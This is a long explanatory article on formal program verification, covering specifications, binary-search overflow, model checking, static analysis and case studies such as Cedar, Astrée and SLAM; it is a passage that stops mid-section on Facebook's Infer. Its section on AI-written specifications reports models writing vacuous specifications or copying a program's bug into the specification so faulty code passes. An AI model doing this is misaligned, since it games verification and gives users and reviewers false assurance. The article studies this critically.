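# Formal Program Verification: How It Is Done, Why Commercial Software Rarely Uses It, and What It Offers Reliable AI Systems

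## What it means to verify a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as that a sorting routine always returns its items in order, or that an operating system never lets one user's program read another's memory. Programmers usually gain confidence in such properties by running the program on examples and checking the results. A proof is based on the program's text instead, and its conclusion holds for every input its assumptions allow, much as a proof in geometry covers all triangles without anyone measuring one.

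In 2024 ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry*, put the task in two symbols. *M* is a formal definition of what a system does, φ is a formal definition of what it should do, and to verify the system is to prove that *M* satisfies φ. The φ is the specification: a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. The *M* has two parts. One is the program. The other is a machine model, the mathematical description of the programming language, the processor and the operating system that the proof assumes. (A processor is a physical object, and nobody can prove theorems about a physical object, only about a description of one.)

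The proof is a chain of logical steps from *M* to φ. For real software it can run to many thousands of lines, far more than a human referee could read with care. So a proof checker, a small program that implements the rules of logic and little else, checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. People can therefore worry less about where a proof came from. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense on the way to a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one.

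### Binary search, and what one can prove about it

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. It looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. A list of a billion numbers takes about thirty looks. In outline:

```
search(a, key):
    low  = 0
    high = length(a) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) / 2        // drop any fraction
        if a[mid] == key:  return mid
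        if a[mid] <  key:  low  = mid + 1
        else:              high = mid - 1
    return -1                         // key is absent
```

Binary search is a short routine, but programmers still get it wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) describes a classroom exercise that Jon Bentley gave professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. After they had spent thirty minutes testing and fixing their own versions, roughly 90% still had bugs. A 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

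What would it mean to verify this routine? There are several different claims one could prove:

- whenever it returns an index other than −1, the element at that index equals the key;
- whenever it returns −1, the key occurs nowhere in the array;
- it never tries to read outside the array;
- it always stops;
- it stops after at most 31 looks, for any array whose length fits in a 32-bit integer.

These are separate theorems. A routine that looped forever would satisfy the first two, since it would never return a wrong answer. The claim about −1 assumes that the array is sorted; in an unsorted one, the routine can discard the half that holds the key and then wrongly report it absent. A claim that a program is verified is therefore incomplete unless it names the property proved and the assumptions made. The proof shows that the system does what φ requires, and if φ includes no time limit, the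 proof does not limit the running time. Ter Beek and colleagues' intuitive description of verification as showing that "the system does what you think it should do and nothing else" is therefore too generous.

### One input or all of them

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a passing test shows only that the program gives the right result for that input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a computer at his university. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing binary search on every input would take far longer, because an array of just ten 32-bit numbers can take 2^320 different values, about 10^96.

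Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception, which is that if a function has few enough possible inputs, trying every one of them is a proof. For example, a function of two yes-or-no inputs needs four tests. Most software has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

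The larger a program is, the more reliable each of its parts also has to be. Dijkstra noted that if a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with a probability of something like *p*^*N*. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, is about 37% likely to be correct.

Dijkstra's way out was to stop treating the program as a sealed box and reason from its structure. In binary search, if the middle element is smaller than the key, then so is everything to its left, because the array is sorted; discarding that half therefore loses nothing. The same goes for the other branch. That argument mentions no particular array and covers arrays of three elements and of three million alike. (Written out properly it becomes a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time execution returns to the top of the loop.)

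Tests still have one advantage over proofs because they exercise the real compiler and processor, whereas a proof is about a machine model that can differ from them.

### The line that overflows

They differ in the line that computes `mid`. Java stores an ordinary integer in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Suppose the search has narrowed to the positions between 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000. Both numbers fit, but their sum, 3,100,000,000, is too large. Java's arithmetic wraps around by subtracting 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, which gives −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read an array element at a negative position, and Java stops with an error. C doesn't guarantee an error, and the results are unpredictable.

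Bentley used binary search in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) to teach careful reasoning about programs. He argued that his version was correct, and then tested it as well. His argument assumed that the midpoint line sets a variable to the average of the two bounds, rounded down, which holds for mathematical integers but not always for a computer's fixed-size integers. Joshua Bloch, who had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon as a doctoral student, later wrote the binary search in Java's standard library with the same line. The fault remained for about nine years, until it broke a user's program. Bloch (2006) described it publicly in *Extra, Extra* and pointed out that it occurs only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

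A bug record at OpenJDK (2004), the project that maintains Java's open source code, shows that this failure occurred in practice two years before Bloch's post. A user made an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except for a 1 at the end, and searched for the 1. The first five midpoints are correct, the fifth being 1,065,624,999. For the sixth, the program adds 1,065,625,000 and 1,099,999,999, which exceeds the limit by about 18 million, and Java reported an attempt to read position −1,064,671,149.

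*A Survey of Binary Search* mentions numerous discussions of whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. Making the machine model explicit mostly settles the question. Bentley's proof is valid and the routine correct over ideal integers, but over 32-bit integers the same text is a different *M*, and it fails. Bentley was aware of this gap. In an exercise from his book, reproduced in the c'est la vie blog post *Programming Pearls*, he calls the proof unfinished by some standards and asks how the reader would rule out run-time errors such as word overflow.

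The theory was even older. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare gave separate axioms for three ways a computer might handle a result that is too large: never completing the operation, returning the largest representable value, or wrapping around. In the example above, a machine that returns the largest value, 2,147,483,647, would compute a midpoint of 1,073,741,823, which is a legal position but lies below `low`. If the numbers in the array are all different and the key lies in the remaining range, the routine then moves `low` backwards, computes the same midpoint again, and loops forever. Hoare warned that a proof relying on one of these axioms need not hold on a machine that satisfies another. In notes from the same period, Dijkstra similarly advised stating at the start which properties of arithmetic the proof needs. Binary search on *n* elements needs exact addition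 up to 2(*n* − 1).

The usual repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000 and never leaves the safe range. Swapping one formula for the other is a small example of program transformation, the systematic rewriting of one description of a program into another, such as a specification into code or source code into machine code. A transformation preserves correctness if the new description allows no behaviour that the old one ruled out, so that anything proved about the old one still holds. Whether a given rewriting does so depends, again, on the machine model. Changing the safe formula back to `(low + high) / 2` makes no difference with ideal integers but reintroduces the bug with 32-bit ones. Even Bloch's original repair for C and C++ relied on the result of a signed overflow, which, as a reader pointed out, the C standard leaves undefined.

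Dasdan checked both formulas with Dafny, a tool that proves code against conditions written beside it. Dafny accepted the safe formula and rejected the other. Dafny's plain integers have no upper limit, so Dasdan had to add the condition that the sum stay at or below 2,147,483,647. Without that condition, the faulty formula would have passed. Python's integers also grow as needed, and Python's own library still computes `(lo + hi) // 2`. Dasdan calls this "still vulnerable", which seems harsh because the line gives correct results in Python. The danger is that somebody copies it into C or Java.

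Even when software comes with proofs and a verified compiler, the user still has to trust the specification, the proof checker, and the model of the machine it runs on. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a future in which software arrives this way, but lists only the first two.

### Origins

The practice of ignoring overflow is as old as the field. Turing's *Checking a large routine* (1949), presented on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of Cambridge's EDSAC computer, contains one of the first proofs of a program, a routine that computes the factorial *n*! by repeated addition. Turing had the programmer write assertions about the machine's state at marked points, so that a checker could confirm each step separately. The programmer also had to name a quantity that keeps decreasing, which shows that the routine stops. In the text, reproduced in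 Leroy's *Program logics, first lecture* (2021), Turing notes that the answer must be less than 2^40, a limit that 15! already exceeds, and that the proof ignores this condition. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) made the method general by attaching a proposition to every connection in a flowchart and defining, for each kind of command, what must be proved to move from the proposition before it to the one after. Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text with the notation *P*{*Q*}*R*, which means that if *P* is true before program *Q* starts, and *Q* finishes, then *R* is true when it does. Machine checking dates from the same years. Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, a formal language with its own proof checker, appeared in 1967. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives a machine-checked version of Turing's routine, which also uses unbounded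 integers and so leaves out overflow.

### Why no tool can do it all

No tool can correctly answer yes or no for every combination of program and property. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers any property that concerns a program's behaviour rather than its wording, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide whether each program has it.

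The reason is easy to see with binary search. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program is a correct binary search. Take some unrelated program *X*, and build a new program that first runs *X*, throws away its output, and then performs a correct binary search. The new program is a correct binary search exactly when *X* eventually stops. The tool would therefore reveal, for any *X*, whether *X* stops, and Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that. (Strictly, these results concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but a single kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 of them, so this is little comfort.)

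The theorem means that every general tool has some limitation, though particular programs can still be proved correct, as in Dasdan's 21 Dafny proofs. Some tools need a person, or now an AI system, to supply the difficult parts of the argument. Others run unaided but raise false alarms. For example, an automatic checker that cannot work out how long the arrays get will flag `(low + high) / 2` even in a program whose arrays never exceed a thousand elements. Other tools miss errors. One that tries only arrays of up to a hundred elements will pass the same line even when it is faulty. Such a tool is not sound, because a sound method never declares a property proved when it is false. Still other tools accept only programs with a manageable number of states, or only languages without unrestricted loops, where a definite answer is always possible.

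## Writing the specification and checking that it says what was meant

All these tools check a program against a specification, but they can't detect when the specification differs from what its author meant. Someone has to translate an intention, such as "sort this list", into a formula. If the formula is wrong, the proof can still be valid, but it proves a different property from the one intended.

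Most specifications of a single routine follow Hoare's *P*{*Q*}*R*, where *P* is the precondition, *Q* is the program, and *R* is the postcondition. The caller must make sure the precondition holds, and the program must then make the postcondition true. For binary search, the precondition is that the array is sorted, and the postcondition states what the returned number means.

### Sorting a list

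Suppose the wish is for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. It should work on every list, so it needs no precondition. A natural first postcondition, in Dafny's notation, is:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

Here `a` is the input, `b` is the output and `|b|` is the output's length. The `ensures` line requires the output to be sorted, meaning that of any two elements, the earlier is no larger than the later. But Dafny would accept a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements to compare. The specification is vacuous, meaning so weak that a useless program satisfies it.

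Some obvious repairs fail. One could require the output to be as long as the input, but then a list of zeros passes. One could also require that the same numbers occur in both, but then the routine may turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 1, 3], which has the right length, is in order and contains the same two numbers. The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as often as before:

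```
    ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset counts repeats but ignores order. Together, the two lines permit exactly one output for each input. Neither line specifies an algorithm, so the programmer can choose any. If the items were records sorted by date, two records with the same date could still come out in either order, and another line would be needed to fix that order.

### "Never", "eventually" and secrecy

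A database has to keep running, whereas a sorting routine returns an answer and stops, so a database's specification concerns the sequence of states it passes through. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) uses TLA+, a language for writing down a system's possible states and steps, to describe three computers that must elect a leader. "There are never two leaders" is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. An automatic tool checks all 38 states the system can reach and finds none with two leaders. If a rule is changed so that a computer can vote twice, the tool returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders.

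Safety properties have the same weakness as "the output is sorted". In another version of the example, a typo stops the system from doing anything, and the safety check still passes because a system that elects nobody never elects two leaders. So the author also needs a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens, here that some computer becomes leader. Liveness usually depends on a fairness assumption, roughly that the system will sooner or later take any step that stays possible. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a leader elected after a century would satisfy the property. An author who needs a leader within ten seconds has to state that deadline, which turns the requirement back into a safety property.

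Secrecy is different because no single run can violate it. Suppose a website must not leak one user's password to another. A single served page does not show whether a different password would have changed it. The property therefore compares two runs: for every public input *x* and any two secrets *s* and *s*′, output(*x*, *s*) = output(*x*, *s*′). Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, calls properties of several runs hyperproperties and notes that they include many security properties and all statistical ones, such as a limit on the 95th-percentile response time. TLA+ cannot express them directly because it evaluates each run separately. A common workaround for secrecy is to treat two copies of the program as one larger program, so that "the two outputs are equal" becomes an ordinary safety property. Whoever writes the specification still has to decide what counts as output.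 If the definition omits running time, a program can satisfy the formula and still leak the secret through how long it runs.

Some requirements have no formal definition yet. Wayne gives the example of an app that recognises birds, which no formal method can prove works unless someone first formalises what a bird is. A requirement that uses the word "harmful" has the same problem.

### How much to state

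The weakest useful specification is that the program does not crash, meaning it never reads outside an array, divides by zero or overflows an integer. This specification is nearly the same for every program in a given language, so it can be written without working out what a particular program is for. It suits old libraries without written requirements, and code that reads untrusted files, where one bad memory access can let an attacker take over. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties, a similarly limited target, for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A program that never crashes can still return wrong results, as the sorting routine that returns an empty list does.

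Stating the full behaviour makes sense when a wrong answer does as much damage as a crash and the right answer is much easier to describe than to compute. Often a few well-chosen properties get most of the benefit. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem needs no description of the compression algorithm. (A program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it too, so it does not cover everything a user wants.)

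Choosing what to prove can be hard even for small components. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before the proof can start, someone must decide whether the property is that items leave in the order they arrived, that no thread ever has to wait for a lock, or only that memory stays intact. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations happen in a single step.

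### How specifications go wrong

A specification that is too strong tends to get noticed because the proof fails even for a correct program, although somebody has to investigate, since a proof can also fail because the prover wasn't good enough. If the specification is too weak, the proof becomes easier and nothing looks wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives the example of a routine that should return the largest number in a list. Despite its name, the postcondition `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result be at least zero, so a routine that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

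Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make every statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce a case from the FaithformBench study in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false step became provable. Likewise, if no input can meet a program's precondition, every postcondition holds, including "the result is both 0 and 1". The specification's writer can detect this by trying to prove something absurd, or by looking for an input that satisfies the precondition.

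A specification can also be right about the program and wrong about its environment, as in Dasdan's binary search before the limit on integers was added. A proof cannot reveal this kind of error, because the description of the environment is one of its assumptions. Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers' records in agreement, has had correctness proofs for years. Yet the testing company Antithesis, in *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), reports finding bugs in every major implementation it tested. Many of these implementations departed from the proofs' assumptions or added features the proofs did not cover.

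### Testing the specification itself

One way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. A good specification of sorting should imply that the output is as long as the input and that sorting a sorted list changes nothing. Neither follows from the first attempt above. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the contest problem of counting the whole numbers *x* from 0 to *L* that make *ax*² + *bx* + *c* divisible by *d*. The main postcondition defines the answer as the size of a set. Another requires the answer to be *L* + 1 if *a* and *b* are zero and *c* is divisible by *d*. This already follows from the main postcondition, but a reader can confirm it at a glance, and a mistake in the main formula would probably contradict it.

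Another check is to introduce a fault into the program and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover the behavior the fault broke. For example, a sorting routine that drops the last item still satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output. A failed proof is less conclusive, because the fault may only have broken an invariant the proof relied on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated a variant of this check in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They altered correct programs, for example by swapping + for −, until they had ten wrong answers for each of 164 tasks, then looked for specifications that accepted any of them.

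### Cedar: running the specification against the code

If the specification is itself a program, developers can also run it beside the real code and compare the results. Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for writing policies such as "interns may not create task lists". An application sends each request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows or denies it. A wrong answer could let somebody read another person's data, so proving only that the authorizer doesn't crash would be far from enough.

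*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote the core of Cedar twice, once in Rust and once in Lean. Customers run the Rust version, which is about 15,700 lines long including a parser. The Lean version serves as the specification and is less than 1,700 lines long. Its decision rule takes only a few lines and allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The team had considered shipping the Lean version, but expected it to be hard to debug and maintain. They had also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the available tools could not handle enough of Rust.

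The team then proved several properties of the Lean version, using about 5,700 lines of proof. They showed that a request is denied if any "forbid" policy applies, that the order of the policies makes no difference, and that every function terminates. Cedar also has a validator, which inspects policies before use, and the team proved that a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. Work on these proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

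None of those proofs cover the Rust code, so the team checks it with differential random testing. They generate random policies, data and requests, run both versions on them and look for disagreements. The main generator first creates a schema, then data that fit it, then policies about those data. If the inputs were purely random, most policies would refer to things that don't exist and would test only the error handling. Each test ran for six hours a day, and most went through millions of inputs in that time.

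By early 2024 random testing had found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Lean and Rust versions, and eleven from testing properties of the Rust code, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Some disagreements came from errors in the specification. The Lean version, for instance, wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another case the two versions measured the length of a text differently because nobody had decided whether to count bytes or characters, and the team dropped the feature.

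Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was the endless loop, which the tests missed because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. The proof work caught it. Another was a mistake in the Rust code for the `in` operation, which checks whether a user belongs to a group, for example. No proof about the Lean version could have found that mistake. The proofs and the tests caught different mistakes, and the Rust code's agreement with its specification has been tested but not proved.

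### Specifications written by AI models

AI systems now write many of the proofs, so writing the specification is a larger share of the human work. Several 2026 studies tested whether AI models can write specifications too. Their percentages differ greatly, mostly because the studies count different things.

Erfan and colleagues gave seven open-weight AI models 11 contest problems from a set of 60 and asked for Dafny programs complete with specifications. With only the problem text, nearly all attempts failed. When the models were also given the routine's signature and Dafny's error messages, Gemma 4-31B produced programs that Dafny accepted for 10 of the 11 problems (90.91%), and GPT-OSS 120B did so for 9 (81.82%). However, a model that writes both the program and its specification can get Dafny to accept the program by writing a specification that requires very little. Erfan and colleagues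 therefore also ran the programs on outside test cases.

Vempaty and colleagues show that a program can pass verification with little proved about it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the 164 short exercises of the HumanEval benchmark, ten times each, using another group's published method of writing Dafny first and translating it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination and array bounds but no general property of the answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a good postcondition need not refer to such a definition, and that the example in the prompt had none to imitate. The results are therefore weak evidence of what Opus 4.7 could do with a better prompt. In their own system, which requires the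 reference, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs on two Rust benchmarks still failed hidden tests.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure specifications separately from programs. Six AI models wrote Rocq specifications for the same 164 exercises. A specification passed if it was proved to accept the known correct answers, about 756 per exercise on average, and was not proved to accept any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.22%. However, specifications written and reviewed by human experts scored only 30.49% on the correct answers alone, with Gemini writing the proofs, so the scores are low mostly because the prover failed to find proofs. Since 78% of Gemini's specifications compiled, the share that was actually right probably lies between 28% and 78%, which is too wide a range to be very informative. The AI models date from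 2025 or earlier, and their most common failure was invalid Rocq syntax, which newer models seem likely to mostly overcome.

A more worrying failure occurs when the program itself is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three AI models 903 faulty C programs and their written requirements, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make verification fail. By a rough automatic classification, only about a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that compiled and matched the requirement. In 185 of 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification. Of these, 74 were classified as having a weak specification, and in the other 111 the AI model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

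A postcondition that repeats the code is the easiest to prove, even if the code is wrong. One of Wang and colleagues' correct programs counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote that formula as the postcondition, and the proof was immediate, as it would have been had the formula been wrong. When it was also given the requirement, which builds the figure up layer by layer, it wrote a specification closer to the requirement, and the automatic prover could not finish the proof. Wang and colleagues also tried having the AI models work out the conditions from the requirement before seeing the code. This barely helped on its own, and with several rounds of correction the success rate on faulty programs rose only from 25% to 29%.

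### Sixteen bug fixes, and what they establish

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Some readers concluded that verifying software now took only a prompt, and others that nobody knew what the proofs were about.

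Tolmach and Klaus, writing for the company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real and call the result good news, but they object to the further conclusion that the code is now correct. A bug report can be checked against the code itself, so it doesn't matter much whether the Lean description that led to it was accurate. At worst, a bad description wastes some time on a false alarm. A claim of correctness, however, depends entirely on the description. If the AI model left out an error path while translating the code into Lean, every proof about the Lean version can succeed even though the missing path contains a bug. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which Claude, asked to describe the implementation of Raft in the software etcd, essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the code.

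They recommend translating the code mechanically, by fixed rules that people can verify once, or at least comparing the two versions on generated inputs, as Amazon did. Antithesis did something similar in November 2026 with two widely used Raft libraries. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the TLA+ descriptions, and people reviewed the safety properties. Antithesis then recorded what the libraries did in test runs and checked that each description allowed the recorded steps. Mismatches and failed proofs exposed bugs in the libraries and gaps in the descriptions. After repairs to both, Antithesis had proofs of Raft's main safety properties for the two designs, and every test run agreed with its description. This is a much better reason to trust the libraries than a list of fixed bugs, though the descriptions have been checked against the code only on the runs that Antithesis tried.

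## Checking programs automatically: model checking and static analysis

Once a specification exists, two families of tools can check a program against it with little human proof work. A model checker explores the states the program can reach. A static analyser examines the program's text without running it. Sound analysers use abstract interpretation, which replaces exact states with approximate descriptions that cover all of them. On large programs, model checkers tend to run out of time or memory, while abstract interpreters tend to raise false alarms.

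### Exploring every state

A program's state consists of the values of its variables and its current position in the code, which together determine what it can do next. A model checker starts from the initial states, computes every state one step away, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it prints the run that led there, like the six-step run that ended with two leaders in the leader-election example. Ter Beek and colleagues attribute model checking's appeal in industry to how little the user has to do, and they consider these runs very useful for debugging.

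The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states, which each new variable multiplies. Binary search has three 32-bit variables, `low`, `high` and `mid`, which together have 2^96 possible combinations, not counting the array. Listing them at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Most are unreachable, but the reachable ones are still far too many. People therefore often run model checkers on a small description of a design, which doesn't show whether the code matches it. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas ruled out model checking because they had to verify the finished code.

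### Handing a formula to a solver

Bounded model checking works on code directly and avoids listing states. The tool copies each loop's body a fixed number of times and gives every variable a fresh name whenever its value changes, which turns the program into a set of equations. It then adds the negation of the property and passes the result to a solver. For two rounds of binary search, on the path where the first element examined is too small, the formula is:

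```
1 <= n <= 2147483647
low0 = 0            high0 = n - 1
mid0 = (low0 + high0) / 2
low1 = mid0 + 1     high1 = high0
low1 <= high1
mid1 = (low1 + high1) / 2
mid1 < 0  or  mid1 >= n
```

All seven lines must hold at once, in 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around. The last line describes the failure, an attempt to read outside the array. One solution is *n* = 2,000,000,000. Then `mid0` is 999,999,999 and `low1` is 1,000,000,000. The next sum, 2,999,999,999, wraps around to −1,294,967,297, so `mid1` is −647,483,648. This solution gives a complete counterexample, an array of two billion elements and a key larger than the element at position 999,999,999. With the safe midpoint formula in both places, the equations have no solution.

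A SAT solver treats each integer as 32 true-or-false variables and addition as a logical circuit. When the values of a few variables contradict each other, it discards every assignment that contains those values, so it can often search a space too large to enumerate.

If the solver finds no solution, this shows only that the program is safe for the rounds in the formula. The shortest array in which the midpoint can overflow has 1,073,741,825 elements. In that array the overflow first happens in the 31st round, so a check of 30 rounds would miss it. Binary search never needs more than 31 rounds, though, so a tool can unroll the loop 31 times and show that a 32nd round is impossible. If it finds no error in those 31 rounds, it has proved that the routine never reads outside any array. Many loops have no such limit, such as one that serves requests until somebody switches the machine off.

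### Calculating with intervals

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, can deal with loops of any length. In its simplest form, the analyser keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each variable. (The same arithmetic can put bounds on a neural network's outputs.) Take a loop that clears an array of 1,000 elements:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    a[i] = 0
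    i = i + 1
```

At the top of the loop, `i` starts in the interval [0, 0]. After one round it may be 0 or 1, so the interval becomes [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. Continuing like this would take a thousand rounds, and a loop without a known limit might take billions. The analyser avoids this with a step called widening. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) describes the standard version, which moves any bound that is still changing straight to the most extreme value the type allows. Here the upper bound has grown, so the interval becomes [0, 2147483647].

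The analyser then checks whether this guess still holds after another round of the loop. The loop condition cuts the interval to [0, 999], adding 1 gives [1, 1000], and merging that with the starting value gives [0, 1000]. This lies inside the guess, so the guess is a loop invariant. `i` is therefore between 0 and 999 whenever the program writes to `a[i]`, so every write is inside the array. The analyser has proved this without stepping through all thousand rounds.

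Widening makes the analysis less precise. After the loop, `i` is exactly 1,000, but the analyser can only combine the invariant with the fact that the condition failed, which gives [1000, 2147483647]. If the next line read `b[i]` from an array of 1,001 elements, the analyser would raise a false alarm. Another pass without widening shrinks the invariant to [0, 1000] and removes the false alarm.

Other false alarms occur because intervals don't capture relations between variables. Suppose binary search runs on an array of 1,000 elements, and `low` and `high` are each somewhere in [0, 999]. The old midpoint formula, `(low + high) / 2`, gives a result in [0, 999], so there is no alarm. With the repaired formula, `low + (high - low) / 2`, the analyser computes `high - low` as [−999, 999], because it hasn't recorded that `low` never exceeds `high` at this point. Half of that is [−499, 499], so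 `mid` appears to lie in [−499, 1498], and the analyser warns that the program may read outside the array. It therefore flags the formula that is safe for every array but not the one that fails on huge arrays. An abstraction that keeps linear relations between variables, such as `low <= high`, avoids this false alarm but needs more computation.

### Airbus: getting to zero alarms

Astrée is an abstract interpreter that checks C programs for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and reads outside an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software had no such errors, and it raised no false alarms. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean a thousand false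 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

Reducing the alarms to zero took work. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines and over 10,000 global variables, for which each analysis took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code, where widening happened so often that a variable's range grew by a factor of 200 in a single step. Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The next group came from a function that interpolates between values in a table. The engineers marked it so that Astrée would analyse each table position separately, which left 11 alarms, and the count eventually reached zero. At least one of those 11 was a real fault. The code checked that two inputs were large enough, then read them again to divide by their sum, and they could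 have changed to zero between the two reads.

Airbus could not ignore the alarms it found implausible, because Astrée continues the analysis after a possible error as if the error had not occurred. Given `Y = 1/X` followed by `Z = 1/X`, it reports only the first division, so one real alarm can hide others.

The programs were also unusually suitable. Software had generated most of their code from diagrams, they ran in one fixed cycle, and Astrée had special abstractions for their digital filters. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running. Its developers extended it to programs with concurrent tasks, and after four years they could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus example in full, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from ANR, the French agency that funded the work.

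The company AbsInt has sold Astrée since 2009. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Bosch and the nuclear supplier Framatome among Astrée's users, and the tool now covers C++ up to the 2023 standard. The restrictions on the style of code remain, and AbsInt recommends a simpler rule checker for ordinary C++.

### Microsoft: checking drivers against rules

Microsoft's SLAM combined model checking with abstraction to check whether device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, obeyed rules such as "never acquire a lock you already hold". SLAM reduced the driver to a program with very few true-or-false variables, perhaps only "the lock is held", and explored all its states. If it found a violation, it checked whether the real code could follow the same path. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if *x* > 0 and later releases it if *x* > 0, with *x* unchanged. The first abstraction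 allows a run that acquires the lock and skips the release. No real run does this, so SLAM added "*x* > 0" as a second variable and repeated the check.

Microsoft shipped SLAM to driver developers inside a tool called Static Driver Verifier. The drivers were much smaller than Airbus's programs, typically thousands or tens of thousands of lines. In 2010 Microsoft's engineers reported that a new version had cut the share of false alarms from about a quarter to under 4% for one common class of driver. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Static Driver Verifier*, the tool passed a driver whenever it failed to prove a violation. A pass was therefore reliable only if the search was thorough and the description of Windows was accurate.

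Microsoft has since retired Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* states that the Windows 24H2 driver kit no longer includes the tool and that certification of new drivers now requires CodeQL, which stores code as a database and runs queries on it. Microsoft made the switch because a dedicated team maintains CodeQL, it works on more kinds of driver projects, and developers can write their own queries. But CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules, and Microsoft had not yet ported them at the time of the announcement. Microsoft seems to have given up some assurance for wider coverage and cheaper maintenance.

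### Facebook: giving up soundness

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Infer, Facebook's analyser, covered tens of millions of lines of code and that developers had fixed over 100,000 of the issues it raised. Infer computes a short summary of each procedure, roughly a precondition and a postcondition, and uses it wherever the procedure is called. After a change, Infer only needs to reanalyse the affected parts, which took about 15 minutes on average.

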